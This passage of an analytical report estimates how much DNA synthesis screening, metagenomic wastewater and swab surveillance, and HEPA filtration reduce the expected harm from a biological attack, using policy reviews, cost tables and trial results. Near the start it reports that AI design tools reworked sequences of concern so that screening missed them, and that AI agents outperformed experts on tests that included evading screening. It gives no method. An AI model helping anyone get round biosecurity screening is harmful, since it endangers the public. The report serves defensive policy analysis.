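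Screening software also has to detect sequences redesigned by AI. A study in *Science* found that AI protein-design tools could rework sequences of concern so that screening software missed them, and developers then patched the software. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four of the patched tools against AI-reworked sequences. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 letters without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two. Laboratory work by NIST, Microsoft and the DNA maker Twist Bioscience is also somewhat reassuring, because AI-designed versions of harmless stand-in proteins did not necessarily work even when they had the right predicted structure.

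That margin may shrink. Chan and colleagues report that AI agents have outperformed the median human expert on a set of tests that included evading screening. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) warn in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, an update from Sentinel Bio, that many current screening protocols may need further patches because of what AI agents can do. They add that screening, which Sentinel Bio has championed, could one day become less robust than they had hoped.

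In a threat model, D may therefore be lower for attackers who use AI than for those who don't. In the earlier example, a notional group's chance of causing an outbreak rises from 1 to 3 in 1,000 with an AI model, and an outbreak would kill a million people. If screening stops half of attempts either way, the model adds 1,000 expected deaths. If it stops half of attempts without the model but only 40% with it, the model adds 1,300. An analyst who applies the same detection rate to both cases will understate the marginal harm of any model that is good at biological design.

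### What happens after a flag

NIST has also tested how suppliers handle real orders. Its scientists regularly buy fragments of viral genomes to make reference materials for diagnostic tests. In June 2025 they placed such an order with one supplier, which flagged it and asked for more information about the customer. NIST then placed the same order with other suppliers, for twelve orders in all. Suppliers followed up on nine before providing the material and processed three without follow-up.

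The 9 out of 12 orders, or 75%, that didn't go straight through can't be used as F, because that figure combines all three factors. NIST lists three possible reasons why the other three orders went straight through: the supplier didn't screen them, it screened them and judged the sequences safe, or it recognized NIST as a legitimate customer. The first is a gap in coverage, the second is a question of detection, and the third may have been a sound decision. Multiplying the 75% by separate figures for C and D would therefore count some failures twice.

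The test also involved a government laboratory that was entitled to the material, so it can't show how often a supplier would turn away someone with bad intentions. It covered only twelve orders, and they were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the 95% confidence interval around 75% would run from about 43% to 95%.

Until recently, US law did not require suppliers to act on a flag. Government guidance only suggested that they refuse worrying orders and report them to the FBI, according to *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024), a staff paper from NSCEB, a congressional commission on biotechnology. The new US policy makes reporting a condition of approval for suppliers. That should raise F, though no published test has yet measured the effect.

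### How much of the market screens

Coverage is the weakest number in the estimate. IFP counts roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA worldwide, with about 33% in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union, but does not give the share that screen. It concludes that two decades of voluntary effort have produced neither enough coverage nor good enough screening, citing red-team exercises, in which testers pose as attackers. Most of those studies are unpublished, to avoid exposing weaknesses, and the industry disputed the methods of the best-known one. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes uptake as uneven worldwide, with many suppliers working under no mandate.

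Analysts sometimes fill this gap with the membership of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of suppliers that have screened voluntarily for more than a decade, but membership is a poor substitute for coverage. Suppose that 20 of 200 suppliers, or 10%, belong to such a body and make 80% of all sales. Someone with a reason to avoid questions may not choose a supplier the way an ordinary customer does, so the share of such buyers' orders that goes to members lies between 10% and 80%, or even below 10%. Joining a body or signing a statement also doesn't prove that a company screens well. The 2024 US framework let suppliers attest to their own screening, and IFP reports that later independent tests found some of those claiming to screen did not do it well enough.

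Partial coverage also protects less than its percentage suggests, because someone refused by one supplier may try another. The notional figures below assume that suppliers who screen catch and refuse every harmful order, and that buyers can't tell which suppliers screen.

| Coverage | Buyers stopped if they give up after one refusal | Buyers stopped if they make up to three attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
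| 20% | 20% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% |
| 80% | 80% | 51% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% |

IFP reached a similar conclusion using a more detailed simulation by the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, which also includes deterrence and arrest. Raising coverage from 10% to 20% had almost no benefit, and the benefit grew quickly only once coverage passed 50% to 60%. IFP therefore set a goal that more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers by 2030, which it calls a target rather than a threshold. Because the simulation's inputs are assumed probabilities, the general shape of the curve relating coverage to benefit is more reliable than any single point on it.

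Reporting refused orders makes a large difference, because a buyer whom nobody reports is free to try again. If each refusal in the table also had a 50% chance of leading to an arrest, 80% coverage would stop 69% of persistent buyers, up from 51%. At 50% coverage, the share would rise from 13% to 34%. IFP illustrates deterrence with LoJack, a hidden transmitter for tracing stolen cars. Theft fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one. The example supports reporting more than partial coverage, since police could follow the signal to the thieves, and in IFP's own simulation, coverage anywhere near 2% prevents very little.

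The simulation also depends on buyers not knowing which suppliers screen. Under the new US policy, the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Grantees need the list to know where they may buy, but it also makes buyers less uncertain about who screens.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

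No rule described here yet makes screening compulsory for a whole market.

| Place | Instrument | Status in late 2026 | Who has to comply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (2024) | Replaced in November 2026 | Applied to recipients of federal life-science funding |
| United States | National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (2026) | Issued; phasing in until October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want their business |
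| United States | S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Proposed | Would extend duties beyond federally funded science |
| European Union | Biotech Act | Proposed | Would bind suppliers and professional users across the EU |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance (2024) | Voluntary | Nobody; it addresses all users and suppliers operating in the country |
| New Zealand | Screening legislation | Proposed | Nobody yet |
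| International | ISO 20688-1 (2020) and 20688-2 (2024) | Published; voluntary unless a law or contract requires them | Makers of short DNA strands (part 1) and of longer fragments, genes and genomes (part 2) |

The American policy is the most developed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how it works. Anyone with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA in the customer's own lab) from approved suppliers. To be approved, a supplier must pass every order of 50 or more letters through a screening service that NIST has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will set the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and run its own red-team tests. A grantee who breaks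 the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

Verified software and red-team tests should raise D, and customer checks and reporting should raise F. The effect on C is harder to judge. The policy applies to people whom a federal agency has already vetted for a grant, who are not the most worrying customers. Even if every grantee complied, the share of harmful orders reaching a careful supplier might barely change. The policy improves security mainly if suppliers apply the same checks to all their customers. NTI notes that suppliers may do so but are not required to, and that companies with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost.

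王 reports two other criticisms of the policy. Gronvall is concerned that it applies only to new benchtop machines, and Esvelt says some of its key terms remain vague, though he welcomes it as a start. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much so quickly. A later administration could also revise the policy without asking Congress.

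The two bills would close much of this gap, and NTI wants their sponsors to merge them and pass the combined bill early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Support is unusually broad, and American DNA makers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI all signed the open letter that FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces. Besides public safety, the AI companies have their own interest in effective screening, because it would lower the marginal harm of their models.

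RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (March 2026) found that no law required screening across the European Economic Area. It estimated an average net benefit of €193 million a year for voluntary guidance, €1.1 billion for making screening a condition of EU research funding, and €4.6 billion for the mandate in the proposed Biotech Act. If those proportions held in the United States, a rule tied to funding would produce about a quarter of a mandate's net benefit. They may not hold, because the estimates depend on assumptions about very rare disasters and how attackers respond. Sentinel Bio also helped fund the study, so it is not fully independent of IFP's simulation, which likewise found that benefits grow faster than coverage.

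Britain's guidance shows how little anyone may know about the uptake and effectiveness of a voluntary scheme. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* dates from October 2024. Sixteen months later, a minister confirmed in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026) that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was still monitoring both. DSIT and RAND Europe have been surveying suppliers to find out more. In August 2026, Berita Harian reported in *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026) that Britain planned, but had not yet imposed, tighter controls on the use of AI in gene synthesis.

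Hopkins argues that conditions on access to the American market may spread screening abroad faster than diplomacy would. For example, IFP spoke to a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants. But even full compliance with mandates in China, the United States and the EU would cover only about 70% of gene-length suppliers. Reaching 80% would require mandates in other countries or suppliers that screen voluntarily.

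### Turning a rule into a number

The most common mistake is to count a rule's protection from the day of its announcement. *Competitive Compliance*, a February 2026 report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), stated that companies serving federally funded researchers "already must screen" under an executive order of May 2025. But that order told agencies to revise or replace the existing framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement arrived 15 months after the order's deadline and won't be in full force until October 2027. A threat model that relied on the report's statement would have counted verified screening as in place at least 20 months too early.

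Published schedules are not much more reliable. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists changes to the 2024 framework's screening requirements that were due on October 13, 2026, but the government replaced the whole framework about three weeks after that date. Goals are also easy to mistake for current figures. Sentinel Bio's figures of 80% for coverage and 90% for suppliers that correctly identify sequences of concern are targets for 2030, so they belong in a scenario rather than a description of the present.

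Until better data exist, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. For illustration, if coverage is 30% to 70%, detection is 80% to 97% and follow-up is 50% to 90%, screening stops between 12% and 61% of first attempts that depend on a commercial order. Uncertainty about coverage accounts for about half of that spread. If a fifth of attempts don't depend on such an order, the range falls to between 10% and 49%. Buyers who try again after being stopped would lower it further, and arrests would raise it.

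An analyst could revise such an estimate for the new US policy in steps. They could raise detection when NIST publishes results for verified screening services, follow-up when reporting begins, and coverage only when a survey or an independent test shows that suppliers are checking customers who have no federal money. In the earlier notional case, raising coverage from 40% to 80% increased the share stopped from 29% to 58%, which would reduce the remaining expected harm by about 41%.

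## Estimating what metagenomic surveillance gains

Unlike synthesis screening, metagenomic surveillance helps only after an attack has succeeded, so in the formula N × Δp × H it mainly lowers H. To account for this in a threat model, an analyst has to estimate how many people will have caught the pathogen by the time surveillance detects it, how much sooner that is than doctors would have noticed, and how likely governments are to act. Researchers have modeled the number of infections in some detail, but there is very little evidence about whether governments would act in time.

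### From sample to public alert

*U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods of detecting pathogens in a sample. PCR-based methods copy chosen stretches of genetic code until there is enough to analyze. They are sensitive and fast but find only what the laboratory chose to look for. Hybrid capture uses molecular probes to pull out genetic material from a long but fixed list of pathogens. Untargeted metagenomic sequencing needs no list, but it costs more and typically takes at least several days.

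In an untargeted system, staff collect wastewater or nasal swabs and send them to a laboratory, where technicians remove some of the background material and sequence the rest. Sequencing produces "reads", each a stretch of genetic code. Software matches the reads to known pathogens and flags any that look worrying, grow more common over time or show signs of genetic engineering. Reviewers then decide which flags are real. At SecureBio, whose detection team was formerly the Nucleic Acid Observatory, frontier AI models now handle the clear-cut cases, which has cut human reviewers' work by about 80% (SecureBio, 2026).

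An unexpected finding also needs confirmation. *High-throughput sequencing reveals the virome characteristics of wastewater in Gansu Province, China* recommends using a fresh sample and a second laboratory method. Health officials then have to judge how serious the finding is, choose a response and tell the public.

According to SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning*, the group takes fourteen days to get from a sample to a result somebody could act on. As of March 2026, its network's fastest time was seven days, for a sample that contained measles. Neither figure includes the time officials would need to reach a decision.

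### What sets the detection threshold

The detection threshold is the share of people who have caught a pathogen by the time an alarm becomes likely. In a city of a million, a system with a threshold of 1% would probably raise the alarm once 10,000 people had been infected. The count includes people who have already recovered, so epidemiologists call it cumulative incidence. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Simulating Approaches to Metagenomic Pandemic Identification* introduces a public tool that estimates the threshold for different designs, such as weekly wastewater sequencing and daily nasal swabs on the same budget of about $1 million a year.

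Sequencing depth, the number of reads taken, has the most predictable effect. Doubling the number of reads roughly halves the detection threshold, because sequencing then yields enough pathogen reads when the pathogen is half as common.

Shedding, the amount of pathogen that infected people release into whatever is sampled, varies much more. Viruses that spread through feces are abundant in sewage, while respiratory viruses are scarcer there and more concentrated in the nose. Consistent with this, SecureBio's *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pooled Swab Sampling for Pathogen Early Detection* found that pooled swabs appear more sensitive than city wastewater.

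The choice of sites determines whose infections the system can detect. A threshold of 1% at one treatment plant applies only to the people whose homes drain into it, and an outbreak elsewhere in the country may be far advanced before it reaches them. Delay also raises the threshold, because the outbreak keeps growing while samples are transported and sequenced. Published thresholds are comparable only if they all refer to the same moment, which should be when the alarm is raised rather than the day of sampling.

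### What a national system would need

The most careful study of sensitivity is the Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, by Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues. They matched 481 wastewater samples from four earlier studies with local infection rates for 11 viruses, then estimated what fraction of reads comes from each virus when 1% of people are infected. For SARS-CoV-2, it was at best about one read in four million. They also calculated how much sequencing a single site would need to collect 100 reads of the virus by the time the outbreak reached a given threshold.

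| Data behind the estimate | Yearly cost per site, threshold of 1% | Yearly cost per site, threshold of 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most sensitive study | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
| Middle study | $271,000 | $7.87 million |
| Least sensitive study | $11.8 million | Over $1 billion |

All three rows describe the same virus and the same untargeted method, yet at a threshold of 1% the costs differ about eightyfold. Grimm and colleagues attribute much of this variation to differences between sewers and between laboratory procedures. An analyst who applies one good site's sensitivity to a whole country could therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

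Lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.01% means catching the outbreak six or seven doublings sooner, or about 20 days if infections double every three days. The table shows that this costs 14 to 29 times as much at the two more sensitive sites. Hybrid capture brings the yearly cost at 0.01% down to between $69,100 and $287,000, but only because its probes already target the virus. For a new pathogen, the figures for untargeted sequencing are the safer guide.

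Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a RAND report, worked out what the whole United States would need against a pathogen that spreads widely before anyone has symptoms. They set the threshold at 1%. In slightly simplified form, their formula for the number of reads per day is:

n = (s × g) ÷ (a × I × u) × 2^(τ/d)

Here s is how many times the same genetic segment must appear in a day before the system flags it (100), and g is the length of the pathogen's genome (30,000 letters). The variable a is the share of reads that would come from the pathogen if everyone had it (1 in 10,000 for wastewater), and I is the threshold. The term u reflects how much longer a read is than the segment (79 letters). The last term accounts for delay, where τ is the time from sample to result and d is how long infections take to double.

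With no delay, the formula gives 38 billion reads a day. Patel and colleagues assume a two-day delay and infections that double every 1.6 days, which raises the figure to about 90 billion. The same system would need about 16 trillion reads a day with SecureBio's fourteen-day delay, and 139 billion with a three-day delay. For a pathogen that spreads this fast, cutting the delay from fourteen days to three reduces the sequencing needed by a factor of more than 100.

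In their summary, Patel and colleagues' main recommendation is to collect 145 billion short reads a day from wastewater at ten major international airports, plus 16 million long reads a day from the nasal swabs of 10,000 volunteers. But the chapter with the calculation gives 90 billion short reads and 515 million long reads. The formula gives 145 billion if short reads average 150 letters instead of 180. It gives 16 million if the long reads are three times as long as the chapter assumes and the pathogen is ten times as common in swabs. Modest changes in the inputs can change the answer greatly, so an analyst should treat every figure here as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

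The chapter estimates the yearly cost at roughly $131 million for wastewater and $129 million for swabs. At the same prices, the summary's numbers imply about $208 million for wastewater and $8 million for swabs. The totals are similar, at $260 million and $216 million, but under the summary's numbers nearly all the money goes to wastewater instead of about half.

Even a system that met this requirement would not contain an outbreak. One percent of the US population is 3.4 million people, and at a doubling time of 1.6 days, half the country would be infected nine days later. Patel and colleagues designed the system to trigger restrictions and the distribution of respirators and air cleaners in time to keep essential workers on the job. An alarm at 1% would be much less useful if nobody had stockpiled that equipment.

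### What runs in 2026

The largest public source of untargeted wastewater data is CASPER, a network of American laboratories that includes SecureBio's. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples collected over two years from 27 sites in nine states. The sites serve 13 million people, about 4% of the US population. The network sequenced around a billion read pairs per sample (the machine reads each fragment from both ends), for a total of 1.2 trillion pairs. A system that met the requirement of 145 billion reads a day would produce that much in about eight days, counting each pair as one read.

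CASPER has grown quickly. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025) reported 487 billion read pairs in the second quarter of that year, double the quarter before but still only about 5 billion a day. The OpenAI Foundation has since given SecureBio $17.2 million to cut the delay from fourteen days to three within a year, raise throughput to 80 billion pairs a week and expand its swab program to three more cities. That throughput would be 8% of the requirement. The laboratory can already process more than 80 samples a week but has run well below that because sequencing supplies are expensive. SecureBio acknowledges that protecting a country would take much more money and effort. Because the group also evaluates AI models, it states that the grant pays only for detection work and puts no limits on what it publishes about OpenAI's models.

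Swab collection is even further from the target. By March 2026 SecureBio had collected just over 16,000 swabs in Boston, fewer than two days of collection would yield under the RAND design.

Another American project, Lungfish (2026), has more than twenty metagenomic wastewater sites. An analyst should check whether its sites overlap with CASPER's before adding the two together.

The federal government's traveler program is larger but has a narrower aim. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, 2026) announced in January that more than a million arriving air travelers had volunteered since 2021, an average of roughly 600 a day, and that the program had analyzed more than 2,600 samples of aircraft wastewater. The program focuses on new variants of seasonal respiratory viruses and other pathogens of concern, and it was still updating CDC's *Traveler-Based Genomic Surveillance Data*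 (2025) in October 2026. As an example of the program's value, CDC says it reported a new influenza subclade to public databases seven days before anyone else did. This lead in publishing a familiar virus's sequence doesn't show how early the program would find an unfamiliar virus, or that anyone would act a week sooner.

CDC has also tried sampling the air in airports. *Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that influenza levels in the air tracked those in swabs and in national clinical data, whereas SARS-CoV-2 levels did not match across sample types. Results for one virus may therefore be a poor guide to another.

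Most American sampling sites don't do untargeted sequencing. Adalja and colleagues report that CDC spent about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance from fiscal year 2020 to 2025, which supported around 1,500 sampling sites and gave 45% of the population some coverage. Most programs use PCR to track expected threats such as measles and influenza. Using 45% as the coverage of metagenomic surveillance in a threat model would overstate it about tenfold, based on CASPER's 4%.

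That money is also running out, since much of it was emergency funding. CDC received about $155 million for fiscal year 2026, and the president's request for 2027 is $70 million. The American Society for Microbiology adds that CDC's advanced sequencing program has $43 million, but the agency estimates it needs up to $175 million. Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up* describes a bill backed by senators from both parties and a request from several health organizations for at least $120 million to keep the national wastewater system running. CDC's 2027 budget request also includes Biothreat Radar, a planned program with metagenomic surveillance at ports of entry. It should be counted as a possible future defense until it is funded and producing results.

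Britain has two relevant programs. In 2025, the government announced that it would rapidly sequence samples from hospital patients with suspected severe respiratory infections. Patel and colleagues thought this program would be the best large-scale example of untargeted detection if it met its goals. The second program, PRISM, monitors wastewater. UKHSA's *Sewage detectives* (2026) explains that one sample can be tested for many pathogens and that the next phase has £3 million in funding. The European Union has funded similar work through a wastewater consortium called GLOWACON. Cooke's *Preparing for the unknown* describes deployments of this technology so far as small.

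| System | Method | Scale | Money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patel and colleagues' design | Untargeted; airport wastewater and swabs | 10 airports; 10,000 swabs a day | About $216 million to $260 million a year (not funded) |
| CASPER | Untargeted; city wastewater | 27 sites; 13 million people | Philanthropic support, including $17.2 million for SecureBio |
| US traveler program | Mainly variants of known respiratory viruses | Roughly 600 travelers a day; over 2,600 aircraft samples in total | Part of CDC's total |
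| US state and local sites | Mostly PCR | About 1,500 sites at the earlier funding level | CDC total: $360 million, then $155 million, then $70 million requested |
| UK PRISM | Many pathogens from one wastewater sample | England | £3 million for the next phase |

Better technology could make coverage much cheaper. Grimm's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* proposes an American system for up to $100 million. Adalja and colleagues cite a Houston program that does metagenomic testing for as little as $500 a sample, and calculate that testing 1,000 sewer systems twice a week at that price would cost $52 million a year. But samples at that price may be sequenced less deeply. At the prices in the RAND report, $500 buys fewer than 300 million reads even if none of it goes to staff or preparation, so an estimate can't combine the Houston price with the sensitivity of a CASPER sample with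 a billion reads.

Falling budgets may also require analysts to lower their estimate of what surveillance contributes. If an analyst set a baseline in 2025, when CDC had $360 million a year, its expected deaths per outbreak already reflect that level of monitoring. If Congress approves only $70 million, surveillance will contribute less than it did in the baseline, whatever the pilots have achieved.

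### What a week of warning is worth

While infections in an outbreak double every d days, raising the alarm t days sooner reduces the number of people infected when the response begins by a factor of 2^(t/d).

| Doubling time | Alarm one week earlier | Alarm 11 days earlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 days | 21 times fewer infections | 117 times fewer |
| 3 days | 5 times fewer | 13 times fewer |
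| 3.43 days | 4.1 times fewer | 9 times fewer |
| 7 days | 2 times fewer | 3 times fewer |

SecureBio hopes to save eleven days. The 1.6-day doubling time that Patel and colleagues use for an undetected outbreak comes from the spread of COVID-19 in China after restrictions ended in December 2022, and changes in how China reported cases may have distorted it. For an outbreak that authorities have detected and begun to control, the report assumes that doubling takes nearly twice as long, close to the 3.43 days in the table. The slower rate gives a more cautious estimate of how much a week of earlier detection would help. But nobody is deliberately slowing an outbreak before it is detected, so the faster rate fits better if the pathogen is that contagious.

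When a pathogen spreads faster, each day of warning is more valuable, but surveillance can gain fewer days. Snyder-Beattie's target is to detect a pathogen by the time 0.1% of people have been infected. Meeting it leaves about 27 days before half the population is infected if infections double every three days, and about 14 days if they double every 1.6 days.

The calculation also needs a baseline. Doctors would eventually notice most dangerous outbreaks without sequencing, so the benefit of surveillance is only how much earlier it detects them. Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*, modeled three ways to find a new pathogen in a deployed military population. For a virus like the original SARS-CoV-2, sampling the environment gave the largest improvement, followed by wearable sensors, and waiting for symptom reports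 was slowest. The advantage shrank for diseases that spread very easily or nearly always cause symptoms. A single figure for lead time would therefore be wrong for many pathogens, and Demarsh and colleagues want a limited deployment to replace some of their assumptions with data.

Delay can remove most of the benefit of surveillance, and analysts who ignore it may not notice. Suppose a laboratory can detect a pathogen in a sample taken when 0.1% of people have been infected, and infections double every three days. If the result takes fourteen days, about 2.5% of people will have been infected by the time it arrives. If officials then take four days to decide what to do, the figure rises to about 6%. The laboratory's reported threshold would still be 0.1%, because it doesn't account for either delay.

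Pilot results need similar care. CASPER's first detection of wild measles came from a single case in an area of more than a million people, and the network had detected measles 21 times by March 2026. That is remarkable sensitivity, but it does not establish a detection threshold for the country. SecureBio warns that nobody has counted the measles cases the network missed in the areas it monitors. Measles is also a known virus, so software can match its reads to a reference, whereas the RAND design requires 100 sightings of the same unfamiliar segment in one day. The results also don't measure detection for the 96% of Americans who live outside the network's area.

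### The chance that anyone acts

An alarm prevents infections only if people respond to it. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) found no standard framework for telling officials whether to worry about a metagenomic result or what to do about it. It describes a 2025 incident in which a contractor sequencing American wastewater reported fragments of SARS-CoV-2 alongside what looked like synthetic material, and could not rule out something malicious. The contractor's report reached health leaders just before a holiday weekend, was full of jargon, and did not explain how the sample had been collected. Experts took several days to establish that the material was laboratory contamination.

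That delay would have been dangerous in a real outbreak, but because this alarm was false, acting at once would have caused needless disruption. Officials faced a similar problem in 2024, when several wastewater sites detected H5 bird flu. Investigators eventually traced the signals to milk processing and farm vehicles rather than human infections. Each such episode makes it harder to predict how people would respond to the next alarm. Requiring more evidence before sounding an alarm reduces false alarms but also raises the detection threshold.

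Information can also fail to reach the people who need it. Adalja and colleagues found that some airport screening data does not routinely go to the cities nearest those airports, and that some surveillance programs have no connection to the local officials who would have to contain an outbreak.

Surveillance has changed outcomes when institutions built the capacity to respond along with the technology. The same Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security paper cites PulseNet, an American network that traces foodborne disease by sequencing bacteria. Its designers gave state and local laboratories common methods, shared data and trained staff, and the network prevents an estimated 270,000 illnesses a year. But PulseNet deals with known bacteria and familiar remedies, such as food recalls, so it is weak evidence of how governments would respond to a new pathogen.

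In a threat model, the share of expected harm that surveillance removes is roughly:

G = A × R × L

A is the chance that the system raises the alarm well before doctors would, R is the chance of a timely response to that alarm, and L is the share of harm that the extra time prevents. Suppose the alarm comes a week early and infections double every 3.43 days. If deaths are proportional to the number of infections when the response starts, L is 76%. If A is 50% and R is 40%, surveillance removes 15% of the expected harm. The model in the earlier notional case would then add about 1,700 expected deaths instead of 2,000. An analyst who counted only the lead time would report fewer than 500.

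Even 76% depends on a response strong enough to stop the outbreak from growing. If the response only slows it, most people may still catch the pathogen, and the extra week helps mainly by giving time to distribute equipment or start work on a vaccine. No published study gives a value for R that an analyst could adopt directly. Unannounced, timed exercises in which officials receive a realistic metagenomic report and too little information would be a better basis for estimating R than any further improvement in sequencing.

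## Estimating what ventilation and filtration prevent

Unlike metagenomic surveillance, clean indoor air can prevent infections without anyone acting on a warning, if the equipment is already running. Both mainly lower H, the harm from an attack that succeeds. Engineers can calculate how much pathogen a given flow of clean air removes from a room, but researchers have struggled to show in trials that people in cleaner rooms get sick less often.

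### How clean air lowers the dose

A person with a respiratory infection breathes out small particles that carry the pathogen and can float for hours. Other people in the room inhale some of these particles, and their chance of infection depends on how much they inhale (the dose). Ventilation and filtration lower the dose by removing particles from the room's air. Most recent trials have used portable units with high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filters, which trap nearly all the particles that pass through them.

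Incoming air mixes with the air already in a room, so one air change per hour replaces only part of the old air. According to Patel and colleagues, one equivalent air change per hour (eACH) removes about 63% of the airborne pathogen in a room in an hour, two remove about 86%, and three about 95%. Contributions from ventilation, filters and far-UVC lamps add up, so a room with 2 eACH from ventilation and 2.5 from filters has 4.5 eACH.

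Those percentages describe a room after the infected person has left. While that person is present, they keep adding pathogen, and the concentration levels off when removal matches emission. That level is inversely proportional to total clearance, which includes natural decay and settling as well as ventilation and filtration. Going from two to three eACH therefore cuts what people inhale by about a third. Reading "95% removed in an hour" as "95% of infections prevented" greatly overstates the benefit.

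### From dose to infection risk

The Wells-Riley model converts a dose into a chance of infection:

P = 1 − exp(−dose)

dose = (I × q × b × t) ÷ (V × λ)

I is the number of infectious people in the room, and q is how much pathogen each one emits per hour. The other person breathes b cubic meters of air an hour for t hours. V is the volume of the room, and λ is total clearance per hour. Researchers measure the dose in quanta, where one quantum is the amount that would infect 63% of the people who inhaled it.

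Suppose, for illustration, that someone inhales a dose of 1 in a room with a clearance of 2 per hour. Their risk of infection is 63%. If portable filters add 2.5 eACH, clearance rises to 4.5, the dose falls to 0.44, and the risk falls to 36%. The filters have cut the dose by 56% but the risk by only 43%. The gap between the two depends on how heavy the exposure was to begin with:

| Dose at a clearance of 2 | Risk at 2 | Risk at 4.5 | Infections prevented |
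| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.3% | 54% |
| 1 | 63% | 36% | 43% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | 10% |

Doses add up over time, so the bottom row could describe one very heavy exposure or fifty days at the dose in the top row. In a long outbreak, cleaner air may delay many infections rather than prevent them, which is still useful if a vaccine is coming.

The model's most important assumption is that air mixes perfectly, so that someone across the room inhales the same dose as someone at the next desk. But someone talking face to face with an infected colleague inhales a much higher concentration of pathogen, before ventilation can dilute it much. The model also assumes that the concentration in the air is steady and leaves out infections through touch. Hay, Brierley and colleagues write in *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (2026)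 that they know of no data on how much each route of transmission contributes. If only half of the infections in the notional case came from shared room air, the filters would prevent about 22% of the total instead of 43%.

### What filters do to particles and viruses

Portable filters remove particles, but the measured reduction depends on the time of day. In *The Effect of Air Purifiers in Schools*, Bonan, Granella and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned purifiers to some of 95 classes in five Milan primary schools. The purifiers reduced fine particulate matter by 33% over the whole day but by only 18% during school hours.

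A larger trial in Nebraska showed the same pattern. *The Efficacy of Portable Air Filters in Classrooms on Indoor Air Quality* (Lau, Bovaird and Nosham, 2026) describes a trial of portable units in 317 classrooms across 51 elementary schools, where the units in the control rooms had no filter. Its statistical model implies that the three types of filter cut fine particles by 30% to 49% in empty rooms. When children were present, two types cut them by about 14% and the third had almost no effect. Children stir up dust and give off particles themselves. The figures for occupied rooms matter more for a threat model because people can infect each other only when they are in the room.

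Two other school studies reported larger reductions. *Class-ACT* (Noakes, Burridge and colleagues, 2025) reported an average cut of 48% in particulate matter in Bradford, England. *Air Cleaners and Respiratory Infections in Schools* reported a 77% cut in two Swiss classes.

Particle levels are an imperfect proxy for pathogen levels because many particles come from traffic and other outdoor sources rather than from people's lungs. *The CHEPA model* (Burridge, 2024) simulated naturally ventilated British classrooms and predicted that HEPA filters would reduce fine particulate matter by 40% to 60% but airborne viral genetic material by only 30% to 50%.

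*Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools*, an American trial that measured viruses directly, had less encouraging results. Each treated classroom had four HEPA purifiers, and each control room had four identical-looking units without filters. Four working purifiers together delivered 720 cubic meters of clean air an hour. In a hypothetical classroom of 200 cubic meters with 2 eACH of ventilation, that would add 3.6 eACH, and the simple model predicts a 64% cut in the concentration of virus. But according to OrthoAtlanta's news summary of the trial, *HEPA Air Purifiers Don't Get Rid Of Airborne Viruses In Classrooms*, the purifiers did not reduce the overall viral load, although the air contained a third fewer kinds of virus.

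### What filters do to illness

| Trial | Participants | Effect on illness or absence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bonan and colleagues | 2,050 pupils in Milan | 17% fewer absences for any reason |
| Lau and colleagues | 317 classrooms in Nebraska | No year-round effect on illness absence |
| *Air Cleaners and Respiratory Infections in Schools* | 38 students in Switzerland | Relative risk of infection 0.73 (95% interval 0.44 to 1.18) |
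| *Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools* | 200 classrooms in the northeastern US | No apparent fall in illness absence |
| Hay and colleagues | 1,158 residents of 91 English care homes | Infection rate ratio 0.92 (95% interval 0.64 to 1.33) |

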